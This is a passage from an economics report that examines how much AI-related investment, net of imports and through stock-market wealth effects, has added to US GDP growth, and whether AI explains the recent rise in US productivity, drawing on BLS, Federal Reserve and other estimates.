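Subtracting all of these imports takes off too much, because they include laptops for households and chips for cars, so Soto and colleagues scale the trade figures down. They start with software, data centres, power facilities and computers. For each, they multiply its share of GDP in the previous quarter by its real growth in the current quarter, then multiply by four to get an annual rate. A small correction makes the result consistent with how BEA compounds quarterly growth.

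They then do the same for imports and exports of computers, peripherals and parts, but first multiply the share of GDP by a weight. The weight, calculated separately for imports and exports, is trade in capital goods divided by the sum of trade in capital goods and consumer goods, excluding food and vehicles. Finally, they add the trade result to the investment contributions.

In an invented example, computer imports are 1.5% of GDP and grow by 10% in a quarter. Without scaling, they subtract 0.015 × 10 × 4 = 0.6 points from annualised growth. If the country imported $300 billion of capital goods and $200 billion of consumer goods that quarter, the weight is 300/500 = 0.6, and the subtraction falls to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 points.

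The weight is rough because it reflects trade in general, not computers specifically. If Americans import more medicines, which count as consumer goods, the weight falls and the estimated drag from servers shrinks, even though nothing about the servers has changed. When servers drive most of the growth in computer imports, as they probably do now, the scaling subtracts too little and overstates the net contribution.

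The choice matters most when gross investment and imports nearly cancel out. In the fourth quarter of 2025, according to figures Axios took from the Fed economists' work, AI-linked investment added 0.75 points to GDP growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, for a net contribution of 0.14 points. If the true import drag had been a quarter larger, the net contribution would have been about zero. So Hatzius's "almost nothing" and TD Securities' negative figure are not far from the Fed economists' estimate.

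Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, estimated that AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Only about half of that was computer hardware, and the rest included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Some of those products go into the data centres and power facilities that Soto and colleagues count at full value. In the other direction, all the net estimates leave out Nvidia's chip design, which Epoch AI put at about 0.3 points.

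Timing explains part of the movement from quarter to quarter. Suppose a dealer imports $10 billion of servers in September and a data centre buys them in January. In the third quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $10 billion. In the first quarter, equipment investment rises by $10 billion and inventories fall by the same amount. GDP does not change in either quarter, but an analyst who subtracts imports from equipment investment and leaves out inventories finds that AI lowered GDP in the third quarter and raised it in the first. Averages over several quarters are therefore safer. The Fed economists' net figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 average about 0.4 points.

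### The third quarter of 2026

Business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, according to BEA's first estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Investment in information-processing equipment grew by 37.4%, in software by 9.6% and in R&D by 7.5%, while housing investment fell by 3.3%. Stronger investment and consumer spending were the two main reasons for BEA's upward revision in November.

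Imports grew too. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton judged from the first estimate that AI investment was making a big gross contribution and a more modest net one. He noted that the main change from the previous quarter was a rise in inventories. Chinn found that AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal in size after the revision, which raised both.

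Analysts at the firm Euler calculated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off growth, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Imports of AI equipment lowered US GDP growth in the third quarter* (2026). The analysts linked part of the import surge to companies buying early, ahead of a 15% US tariff on polysilicon products due to start on 4 December. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). The two estimates use different methods and may not cover the same months, but together they also suggest a net contribution close to zero.

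Imports help explain why American demand grew faster than American output, because an imported server counts toward demand but not toward GDP. Consumer spending and private fixed investment together grew at an annual rate of 5.8% in the third quarter, according to BEA, while GDP grew at 4.3%.

### What would have happened without the boom?

All these estimates are accounting, so none of them shows how much growth the boom caused. The newsletter Platypus Economics notes of its own chart of AI's contribution that without the boom, "labor and capital would have gone somewhere else", and interest rates and electricity prices might have been lower.

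There are signs that AI is displacing other investment. Knightley finds that business investment other than computers and software fell year on year for six quarters in a row from late 2024. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026), the economist Dean Baker describes widespread reports that businesses cannot find construction workers, and notes that spending on structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, so other firms that need computers now pay more for them.

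None of this shows how much investment AI has displaced. Factory construction was bound to slow after the rush that followed the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidised semiconductor plants. Baker attributes part of the shortage of construction workers to deportations. The 10-year Treasury yield has risen by about one percentage point in the past year. Many people attribute most of that rise to AI spending, but Baker suspects that investors may simply expect the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates higher.

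Displacement matters less for imported servers than for buildings and software, because buying a server from Taiwan or Mexico takes few workers away from other American projects. But imported servers also add almost nothing to GDP. The net contribution comes mostly from software and construction, so it is the part of the estimate most exposed to displacement.

Spending can also raise total output by more than its own cost, as when a builder spends wages earned on a data centre and shops sell more. Economists call the ratio of the rise in output to the spending a multiplier. Chinn thinks the multiplier on AI hardware may be small, though data-centre and power-station construction are likely exceptions. Multipliers are also smaller when the central bank is fighting inflation. Consumer prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and Brown notes that the strong economy gives the Federal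 Reserve more room to raise interest rates. If it raises them because of AI spending, other borrowers will cut back.

### Share prices and consumer spending

The AI boom also affects growth through the stock market, because people who own shares feel richer and spend more when share prices rise. None of the estimates in the table include this wealth effect. Bigot and Espic (2026) compared how changes in wealth affect the spending of high-income and low-income households. They attributed about half of 2025's 2% growth in consumption to rising wealth, according to Chinn's Econbrowser post *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). Consumption is about two-thirds of GDP, so this implies roughly two-thirds of a percentage point of GDP growth.

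Knightley gets a smaller figure with a simpler method. Households' financial assets rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT. Federal Reserve research from 2025 estimated that the richest fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, and the rest about 7.5 cents. Most of the gains went to the richest fifth, so Knightley assumes an average of 1.5 cents. That gives about $500 billion of extra spending over that period, or $144 billion a year, about 0.44% of GDP.

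Both figures overstate AI's part because they include all gains in wealth. Share prices would probably have risen somewhat without AI. Some of the extra spending also goes to imports. If AI accounts for half of the gains, the wealth effect still adds 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points a year to growth, not far below the Fed economists' recent average for investment's net contribution. Consumers' direct spending on AI is tiny by comparison. Bank data that Knightley cites suggest that only 2–3% of American households pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month.

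The wealth effect can also slow growth. Real household wealth grew by 5% in 2025. Chinn calculated in August 2026 that if it did not grow in 2026, consumption growth would fall by about one percentage point and GDP growth by about two-thirds of a point. A fall of about 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to keep wealth from growing. The loss in GDP growth would be nearly as large as the 0.73 points that AI-linked investment added, net of imports, in the first quarter of 2026.

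## What do the productivity figures show so far?

US labour productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s, but only at about its long-run average. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), has grown by 2.2% a year since 1947. Total factor productivity grew by 0.8% in 2025, close to its average of 0.9% a year since 1987.

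### Growth since 1990

BLS compares periods by business cycle, from one peak in the economy to the next, so that each average takes in a recession as well as a recovery. The current cycle began at the end of 2019 and has not finished. These are BLS's annual growth rates for private nonfarm business, in per cent:

| Period | Output | Hours | Labour productivity | TFP | Capital deepening and worker composition |
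|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| 2000–07 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 2007–19 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2019–25 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1987–2025 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The last column is labour productivity growth minus TFP growth. Labour productivity growth rose by 0.7 percentage points between the last two cycles, and a little over half of that came from TFP. Labour productivity and TFP are both still growing more slowly than in 2000–07.

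Measured productivity growth depends heavily on the starting date because of the pandemic. In 2020 businesses laid off mostly less-skilled workers, which raised average output per hour. The effect reversed as hiring recovered, and productivity fell by 1.5% in 2022. According to *Q1 2026*, growth to the first quarter of 2026 averaged 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 but only 1.4% a year from early 2021, when productivity was unusually high. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, starts in early 2023, just after the fall, and gets 2.5% a year for the business sector, which is nonfarm business plus farming. The rate since 2019 is the safest of these because it includes both the jump and the fall.

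The improvement is smaller in manufacturing. Output per hour in factories has grown by 0.4% a year since 2019, up from 0.1% in the previous cycle. It rose by 2.0% in 2025, the best year since 2010, but in the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annualised rate of only 0.3%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). BLS measures factory output by a different method, so these rates aren't exactly comparable with those for nonfarm business.

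### 2024 and 2025

Labour productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. In percentage points, BLS splits the two years like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital deepening | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Worker composition | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Labour productivity growth | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Slower TFP growth accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. Capital deepening also slowed a little, even though companies were spending record sums on data centres. Capital input grew by 2.7% in both years, but hours worked fell by 0.1% in 2024 and rose by 0.4% in 2025, so in 2025 the same growth in capital was spread over more hours.

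Capital input didn't speed up, partly because it measures the services of the whole stock of buildings, machines, software and research, and a large part of each year's purchases only replaces what has worn out. The 2024 figures, the latest that BLS breaks down by type of asset, also show no sign of a boom in computing equipment. Information-processing equipment contributed 0.3 points to capital input growth, down from 0.5 in 2019, and its contribution had fallen for two years in a row. R&D contributed 0.7 points and software about 0.8.

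There are early signs of a change in 2026. In the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's quarterly series on capital and TFP, capital input grew at an annualised rate of 2.9% from the third quarter of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, and 3.2% in the second quarter.

### Why the latest year's capital figures are rough

For the latest year, BLS puts all equipment in one class instead of the many classes it uses for earlier years. The difference matters when the mix of equipment is changing quickly.

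BLS weights each type of asset by its rental price, the amount a firm would have to charge per year to cover the asset's depreciation and earn a normal return. Servers lose value fast, so their rental price per dollar of value is much higher than that of machine tools, for example. In an invented example, the equipment stock consists of $10 billion of servers, which rent for 40 cents a year per dollar of value, and $90 billion of other machines, which rent for 15 cents. In one year the stock of servers grows by 40% and the stock of other machines by 1%.

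The detailed method weights equipment by its share of total rent. Servers account for $4 billion of the $17.5 billion, so their weight is 23% and equipment input grows by about 9.9%. If all equipment is treated as a single class, the weights are instead shares of the stock's value. Servers then count for only 10%, and equipment input grows by 4.9%.

If something like this happened in 2025, the published figure for capital deepening is too low and the one for TFP is too high, because TFP is calculated as the remainder. Applying one depreciation rate to all equipment has the opposite effect, because it keeps servers in the measured capital stock for too long. That error is probably the smaller of the two in the first years of a boom, so BLS seems more likely to lower its 0.8% figure for 2025 TFP growth than to raise it when it adds the detailed capital data. Revisions to output or hours could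 still outweigh this.

### Adjusting for how hard people and machines work

Measured TFP can rise when businesses get busier, even if they haven't found a better way to work. A restaurant that fills up on a Saturday, for example, serves more meals with the same waiters and ovens. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove this effect by estimating utilisation, meaning how hard employees work and how many hours a week firms run their equipment.

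Nobody can measure effort directly, but the economists Susanto Basu, John Fernald and Miles Kimball set out a way to estimate it in 2006. When firms need to raise output quickly, they ask people to work both longer and faster, and they run machines for more hours. Statisticians can observe the length of the working week, so the economists use it to estimate changes in effort and machine hours. Subtracting growth in utilisation from TFP growth gives utilisation-adjusted TFP growth.

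The San Francisco Fed's latest figures, published in August 2026, cover the business sector. They are annualised percentages, and the last column is the average of the four quarters.

| | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
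| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

On these estimates, all of the year's TFP growth came from using workers and machines more intensively, and adjusted TFP fell slightly. That does not necessarily mean American firms became less efficient. If people worked longer weeks for another reason, such as a staff shortage, the method would count that as more intensive use of both workers and machines. The estimates also predate an upward revision to second-quarter productivity and leave out the strong third quarter.

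Li, an economist at the San Francisco Fed, uses the same data to show that adjusted TFP has grown by 0.7% a year since early 2023, compared with 0.5% in 2005–22 and 2% in 1996–2004. Capital investment and higher utilisation together added 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, nearly double their contribution in 2005–22. Firms can't raise utilisation indefinitely, so some of the recent growth in labour productivity will probably not last.

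The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses past data to estimate the probability that the underlying trend has changed. Its statistical model assumes that the economy spends long stretches in either a high-growth or a low-growth state, with quarterly figures fluctuating around that state's average. As of the end of 2025, the estimated probability that the economy was in the high-growth state was 57% based on labour productivity, but 21% based on utilisation-adjusted TFP. These estimates do not include the weak first half of 2026.

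Neither number confirms or excludes a boom. The model's results were also inconclusive when the researchers gave it only the data up to 1997, by which time the late-1990s boom had begun, and the result for labour productivity was again the more optimistic.

### How far the first estimates move

BLS first reported that productivity grew at an annualised 2.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later it cut the figure to 1.8%, according to Reuters (2026), and by June it was down to 1.6%. Other recent quarters have moved as well:

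| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.4% | 1.4%, then 2.1% |
| Q3 2026 | 3.6% | |

The estimate of productivity growth for the first quarter of 2026 came down because BEA cut its figure for output. Output growth was revised from 1.5% to 1.0%, while hours growth stayed at 0.7% (Quartz, 2026). The second-quarter estimate stayed at 1.4% in its first revision in September, according to dpa-AFX's *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps By 1.4% In Q2, Unrevised From Preliminary Estimate* (2026). By November it had risen to 2.1%, according to *US nonfarm output per hour rises at 3.6% annual rate in third quarter* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site JRJ.

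The 3.6% estimate of third-quarter productivity growth will probably rise, because BEA has since raised its estimate of that quarter's GDP growth by 0.9 percentage points. Nonfarm business produces about 76% of GDP, so if the whole revision belongs to that sector and hours don't change, productivity growth would be about 4.8% for the quarter and 2.4% over the year.

Year-over-year growth rates can also mislead. Productivity grew by 2.8% in the year to the first quarter of 2026 but by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, even though quarterly growth in the third quarter was the fastest in a year. The annual rate fell because the strong second and third quarters of 2025 had dropped out of the comparison.

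### Where the noise comes from

Most of the movement in quarterly productivity comes from output. In the four quarters of 2025, business-sector output changed at annualised rates of −1.1%, 5.1%, 5.5% and 2.7%, while hours changed by −0.1%, 0.6%, 0.3% and −0.1%. Productivity growth therefore swung from −1.0% to 5.2% within half a year, but American workers' efficiency is unlikely to have changed that much.

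Some of the swing was real, since employers don't hire and fire in step with each quarter's sales, but some was probably measurement error related to trade. Early in 2025 companies rushed to import goods ahead of new tariffs. Higher inventories should have offset the extra imports in GDP, but BEA estimates the two from different sources, and a mismatch between them distorts the total. If BEA misses 0.3% of a quarter's output, annualised productivity growth for that quarter is understated by about 1.2 percentage points.

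Errors in hours are less visible and last longer. BLS gets most of its hours data from a monthly survey of employers, and uses a household survey for the self-employed and for unpaid overtime. Once a year it corrects the employer survey against a near-complete count of jobs from unemployment insurance records. The correction in early 2026 lowered estimated hours in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, which raised estimated productivity because the output figures didn't change.

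In January 2026, BLS put productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9%. After the correction, the figure for the business sector was 2.6%. The 0.7-point difference is as large as the gap in growth between the disappointing 2007–19 cycle and the current one. The correction also raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%.

*Q1 2026* explains why the corrected figures may also be wrong. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants when they report their headcount to the survey, which carries no legal risk, but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. Correcting the survey to match the records would then remove workers who are still on the job. If the number of missing workers grew in 2024 and 2025, productivity growth in those years is overstated, whereas a steady undercount would affect only the level of productivity.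 The private sector has roughly 135 million employees, so wrongly removing another 270,000 in a year would add about 0.2 points to that year's growth.

### The United Kingdom, the euro area and Japan

Headline productivity rates from different countries often measure different things. The American figure covers only nonfarm business, while the main British one covers the whole economy. The OECD uses GDP per hour worked for the whole economy in every country. It takes GDP from national accounts that follow the System of National Accounts and counts only hours people actually worked, excluding holidays and sick leave. To compare levels, it converts each country's GDP with purchasing power parities, exchange rates that equalise the cost of the same basket of goods. Growth rates don't need converting, because each country's output is already in its own constant prices.

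Growth rates are hard to compare between countries, however, because a country whose statisticians adjust computer prices fully for quality will report faster growth in computer investment than one whose statisticians don't. When the OECD estimates multifactor productivity, its name for TFP, it therefore assumes that the price of computing and communications equipment, relative to other assets, has followed the American pattern everywhere. This makes the capital estimates comparable but does not correct GDP.

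For comparison, the U.S. figure can be roughly converted to cover the whole economy. Nonfarm business makes up 76% of GDP, and its productivity grew 2.1%. If productivity in the sectors that BLS leaves out didn't change, growth for the whole economy would be about 1.6%.

McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose by 2.5% over the same year, as output grew by 2.0% and hours fell by 0.5%. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew by 1.3%, or 5.3% at an annualised rate. So the latest year of American productivity growth is not exceptional, although most AI spending has been in the United States. Over a longer period, the United States is well ahead. Its rate since 2019 converts to about 1.7% a year for the whole economy, compared with roughly 1.2% in Britain.

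Even the British rate depends on how statisticians count hours. The UK's Office for National Statistics has just changed its method. The old one relied on a survey that asks people how long they worked, and it recorded more hours than employers' payroll data implied. Output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8% above its 2019 average by the new method, but only 3.4% above (about 0.5% a year) by the old one.

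Other large economies are growing more slowly than the United States. OECD data cited by McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles show that GDP grew 0.8% in the United States and 0.7% in the United Kingdom in the third quarter, not annualised. GDP was flat in Italy and Japan and fell in France. But GDP growth is not productivity growth. Japan's working-age population is falling, so its output per hour can rise while its GDP stays flat.

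## Is AI behind the recent rise in US productivity growth?

AI probably explains only a small part of the recent rise in US productivity growth so far. Growth picked up before most firms began to use generative AI, the kind that writes text and code, and the biggest recent gains have come in industries that sell software and computing. Economists who credit AI with much more usually count all software as AI, or include gains at the companies that make AI as well as at the companies that use it.

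### Brynjolfsson's take-off

In February 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, wrote in the *Financial Times* that the productivity take-off from AI was finally visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) sets out his reasoning. BLS had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. Yet running estimates put fourth-quarter GDP growth at an annual rate of 3.7%. If output was growing that fast with so few new workers, output per worker must have been rising. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of 1.4% over the previous decade, and wrote that the country was moving from investing in AI into a "harvest phase".

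BLS now puts productivity growth in 2025 at 2.2%. This is lower than expected partly because GDP grew at an annual rate of only 0.2% in the fourth quarter, 3.5 points below the running estimate. That gap made the quarter's output about 0.9% lower than estimated, which took about 0.2 points off growth for the whole year.

Productivity growth of 2.2% is fast compared with a weak decade but slow compared with 2024, when productivity grew by 3.0%. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, it grew by 2.1%. More firms used AI each year, so if AI were the main cause of the recent rise, growth should have increased over this period unless something else was slowing it.

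Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. The revised job figures also persuaded the economist Alex Imas. He had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity* that the gains researchers find on individual tasks were not yet showing up in national statistics, but in March 2026 he said the latest data showed signs of them. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Executives who have spent heavily on AI have good reason to mention it. The job figures show that firms hired very few people, but not why.

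### Counting software as AI

*AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) estimates a much larger effect from AI. Labour productivity in nonfarm business grew by 2.0% a year from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.8% a year from 2012 to 2017. The paper attributes half of the 2.0%, and half of the 1.2-point acceleration, to software and software research. It concludes that AI is already visible in the official productivity figures.

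Their method splits the economy into an "upstream" sector, which produces lasting commercial knowledge such as software, and a "downstream" sector, which uses that knowledge to make everything else. Better software technology can then raise labour productivity by two routes. Software producers may get more out of their own workers and machines, which the economists call the production effect. Firms in general may also equip their workers with more software, which they call the use effect. Each effect is the size of the relevant activity multiplied by its growth rate, as in ordinary growth accounting. For 2017–24 the figures, which are rounded, look like this:

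| | Size, as a share of value added | Growth per year | Contribution, in points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production effect | Software industries, 6.3% | Their TFP, 5.6% | 0.37 |
| Use effect | Income earned by software capital, 6.9% | Software capital per hour worked, nearly 10% | 0.67 |
| Total | | | About 1.0 |

The "software industries" are publishing (which includes newspapers as well as software), data processing and internet services, and computer systems design. Software capital covers the programs that firms buy or write, plus research on software, which the national accounts place under R&D. The economists include this research because much of the cost of training AI models is counted there. They estimated from a government survey of business R&D that it made up 45% of all American business R&D in 2022. The two kinds of software capital contributed nearly equally to growth.

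The formula also explains why new technologies usually take a long time to affect national figures. Steam technology improved by about 3% a year between 1760 and 1800, but the steam industry was only about 0.2% of the British economy, so it added about 0.01 percentage points a year to productivity growth. The software industries' share of the economy is already about thirty times as large, so a similar improvement in software shows up much sooner.

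The calculation measures software's contribution well, but not AI's, because software also includes payroll systems, video games and online shops. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion holds only if software can stand in for AI, and that further research is needed to show that advances in AI caused the acceleration.

The dates are also a problem. The economists start in 2017 because Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, that year. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so five of the seven years of growth came before most firms had any generative AI to use.

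Software contributed half of annual growth in 2012–17 (0.4 of 0.8 points), the same share as in 2017–24. If advances in software had been the main reason for the acceleration, that share should have risen, but the rest of the economy sped up in the same proportion. Something other than software must explain the other half of the acceleration, and it may explain some of the software half too, since firms buy more software when business is good.

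### Do AI-heavy industries have the biggest gains?

If using AI raises productivity, the gains should be largest in the industries that use it most. The most striking figures come from the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there rose by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

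Output per worker in the information sector has long grown faster than in other sectors. It rose by 7.7% a year on average from 2010 to 2026, so about six points of the latest year's 13.7% growth are unusual. If the sector produces about 5% of GDP, those six points added roughly 0.3 points to national productivity growth over the year. That is a lot for a sector that employs only 1.8% of American workers, though a single year's growth may not last.

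Eric Basmajian, founder of the firm EPB Research, looked at a wider group, the information, finance and professional services industries. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) reports his results, which are growth rates of output per worker in per cent a year:

| | 2005–22 | Since the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Information, finance and professional services | 2.2 | About 5 |
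| Rest of the private economy | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The three AI-heavy industries account for nearly two-thirds of the speed-up in productivity growth, ignoring the effect of workers moving between industries. They have about 15% of the jobs but produce roughly a quarter of private output, so their 2.8-point acceleration adds about 0.7 points to overall growth. The 0.5-point acceleration in other industries adds about 0.4 points.

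Soto and colleagues compared the same three industries, their high-exposure group, with a medium-exposure group (wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing, education and health) and a low-exposure group (utilities, construction, transport and warehousing, and leisure and hospitality). They were less convinced of an AI effect. Productivity grows faster in the high-exposure group, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly consistent over time. The economists say a widening gap could be early evidence of an AI effect, although exposed industries may have been on a different path anyway.

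The two comparisons differ partly because Soto and colleagues divide output by hours rather than by workers, and because their July note came out before second-quarter industry figures. The starting point probably matters more, since Basmajian starts from the low point at the end of 2022, when many technology firms were overstaffed. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics agrees that over-hiring explains the first round of job cuts in computing and communications. But he points out that firms kept cutting jobs while their output boomed, and concludes that AI is making a large contribution.

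*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, Kansas City Fed, 2026) compares productivity growth in each industry with the share of its firms that report using AI. From late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity grew about two percentage points faster on average in industries where that share was 10 percentage points higher. AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in growth between industries. This correlation can't show how much AI added, because industries such as information were already growing fast before generative AI existed, and productive firms may be quicker to adopt it.

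The two economists then asked a better question, whether AI use explains which industries contributed more to national productivity growth than they had in 2010–19. An industry's contribution combines its productivity growth with its share of output. AI use accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions changed. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers report using AI.

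The gains also came from a narrow part of the economy. Çakır Melek and Miller ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. The lowest-ranked industries, which together produce about 64% of value added, contributed nothing on net, and the rest produced all of the 2.5% annual growth. The largest contributors were retail trade, information, professional and technical services, and property. These four industries also led in 2010–19, but their contributions have nearly doubled on average. It is easy to see how AI would help computer programmers, but harder to see how it would have helped shops and landlords so much by 2025.

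In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, tested six measures of how exposed each industry is to AI. One was an index of actual use built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six predicted which industries had slower growth in hours worked after 2022, or which had faster productivity growth up to 2024.

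Detailed industry data end in 2024, and the Kansas City Fed's data end in mid-2025. Luck says his results rule out only effects big enough to move whole industries by 2024. AI systems that can do long tasks with little help have spread mostly since then, so the jump in the information sector in the year to mid-2026 does not contradict his results.

### Making AI and using it

Data centres belong to the information sector and employ few people. When one opens and sells computing to other firms, output per worker in the sector jumps, but national productivity gains little unless those firms produce more with it. High productivity in the information sector therefore isn't enough to show that AI is making American workers more productive, because it could just reflect the boom in selling AI.

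The sector's figures fit that description fairly well. *Human Resources Director* calculates that the sector's real output rose by 35% from the fourth quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2026, while payrolls fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by 50%, and about three-quarters of that came from higher output rather than fewer jobs. According to Çakır Melek and Miller, growth within the sector has shifted from broadcasting and telecommunications towards data processing and publishing, the parts that sell cloud computing and software.

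In a draft follow-up paper, *Is Software Eating the World*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) warn that national and industry averages mainly reflect what a few companies do. Those companies make most of the world's investment in leading AI models. Cloud computing adds to the distortion. When a bank rents its AI instead of owning it, the return on the equipment appears as profit in the software industry, although the bank uses the equipment.

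In their earlier figures, too, much of software's contribution came from the industries that make it. These industries produce about 6% of output but accounted for nearly 0.6 of the 1.0 points that software contributed. That includes the whole production effect and about a third of the use effect, or 0.2 points a year, from software they used themselves. The rest of the economy's use of software added between 0.4 and 0.5 points.

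The gains are still real when American firms sell the computing to foreigners or to consumers. But they will grow only as fast as those sales, while most forecasts of an AI transformation assume AI will improve work in every industry.

The United States has most of the companies that make AI models, but firms in Toronto and Berlin can use the same models as firms in New York. If using AI were the main cause of the US rise, productivity growth should also be picking up in other countries. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* found barely any such rise in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, *Human Resources Director* reports. He thinks the American rise comes largely from technology companies with flat or shrinking payrolls.

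Britain may be an exception, because its latest official figures, published after his analysis, show output per hour up 2.5% in a year. The American lead over Europe also predates generative AI. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software added 0.47 percentage points a year to American productivity growth in 2015–19, compared with about 0.2 points in ten European Union countries, mainly because American firms added software faster and American software producers improved more.

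### The Federal Reserve staff's assessment

In a broad review of the evidence published in November 2026, economists at the Federal Reserve Board conclude that AI's effect on national productivity growth appears small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*). Their main reason is that the pickup in growth mostly began before generative AI spread. They also note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, which limits how much it could have contributed. AI has affected early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but the economists find only small and mixed effects on the labour market overall.

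They agree with Bontadini and colleagues about when the pickup began but not about what to call its cause. Technology companies were already using machine learning to forecast demand in the 2010s, and Bontadini and colleagues count that as part of the same wave of AI. On that definition, AI could have helped raise productivity from 2017 onwards. But that rise would then be a poor guide to what ChatGPT and its successors have added, which is what most people want to know.

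The Fed economists do expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They did most of their analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the information sector's strong second quarter or the fast national growth in the third quarter.

The San Francisco Fed's figures also allow for a small contribution from AI. International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports that business-sector productivity has grown one percentage point a year faster since early 2023 than in 2005–22, when growth averaged 1.5%, but still more slowly than the 3.3% of 1996–2004. Capital investment and harder use of workers and machines explain roughly 0.6 points of the acceleration. Utilisation-adjusted TFP explains only 0.2 points, and a more skilled and experienced workforce explains the remaining 0.2 or so.

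AI could account for some of the productivity growth that comes from investment. San Francisco Fed researchers say that the improvement so far reflects better tools for workers rather than the broader efficiency gains that total factor productivity (TFP) is meant to measure. But detailed BLS figures show that computers and other information-processing equipment contributed less to capital growth in 2024 than in 2019. Any boost from AI equipment must therefore have come mostly after 2024.

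### What each explanation predicts

Several other things have changed in the American economy since 2020, and any of them could have raised output per hour. They should leave different traces in the figures:

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Firms use AI to do more | Gains grow as AI spreads, mostly in industries that use it most | Growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in the latest year; AI use explains little of the change by industry |
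| Firms sell more AI and computing | Output per worker jumps in the information sector | Up 13.7% in the latest year, against a usual 7.7% |
| Firms shed workers they had kept on | A one-off gain, largest where firms had kept the most | Hours slowed most in those industries after 2022 |
| Few new workers are available | More capital per hour, but no rise in TFP | Hours barely grew, but TFP rose by 0.8% in 2025 |
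| New firms and job changes after the pandemic | Gains from about 2021 as workers move to better firms | Retail was a top contributor; no direct measure of the effect |
| The business cycle | Firms use workers and machines harder; adjusted TFP doesn't rise | Utilisation rose by 1.5% and adjusted TFP fell by 0.4% in the year to mid-2026 |

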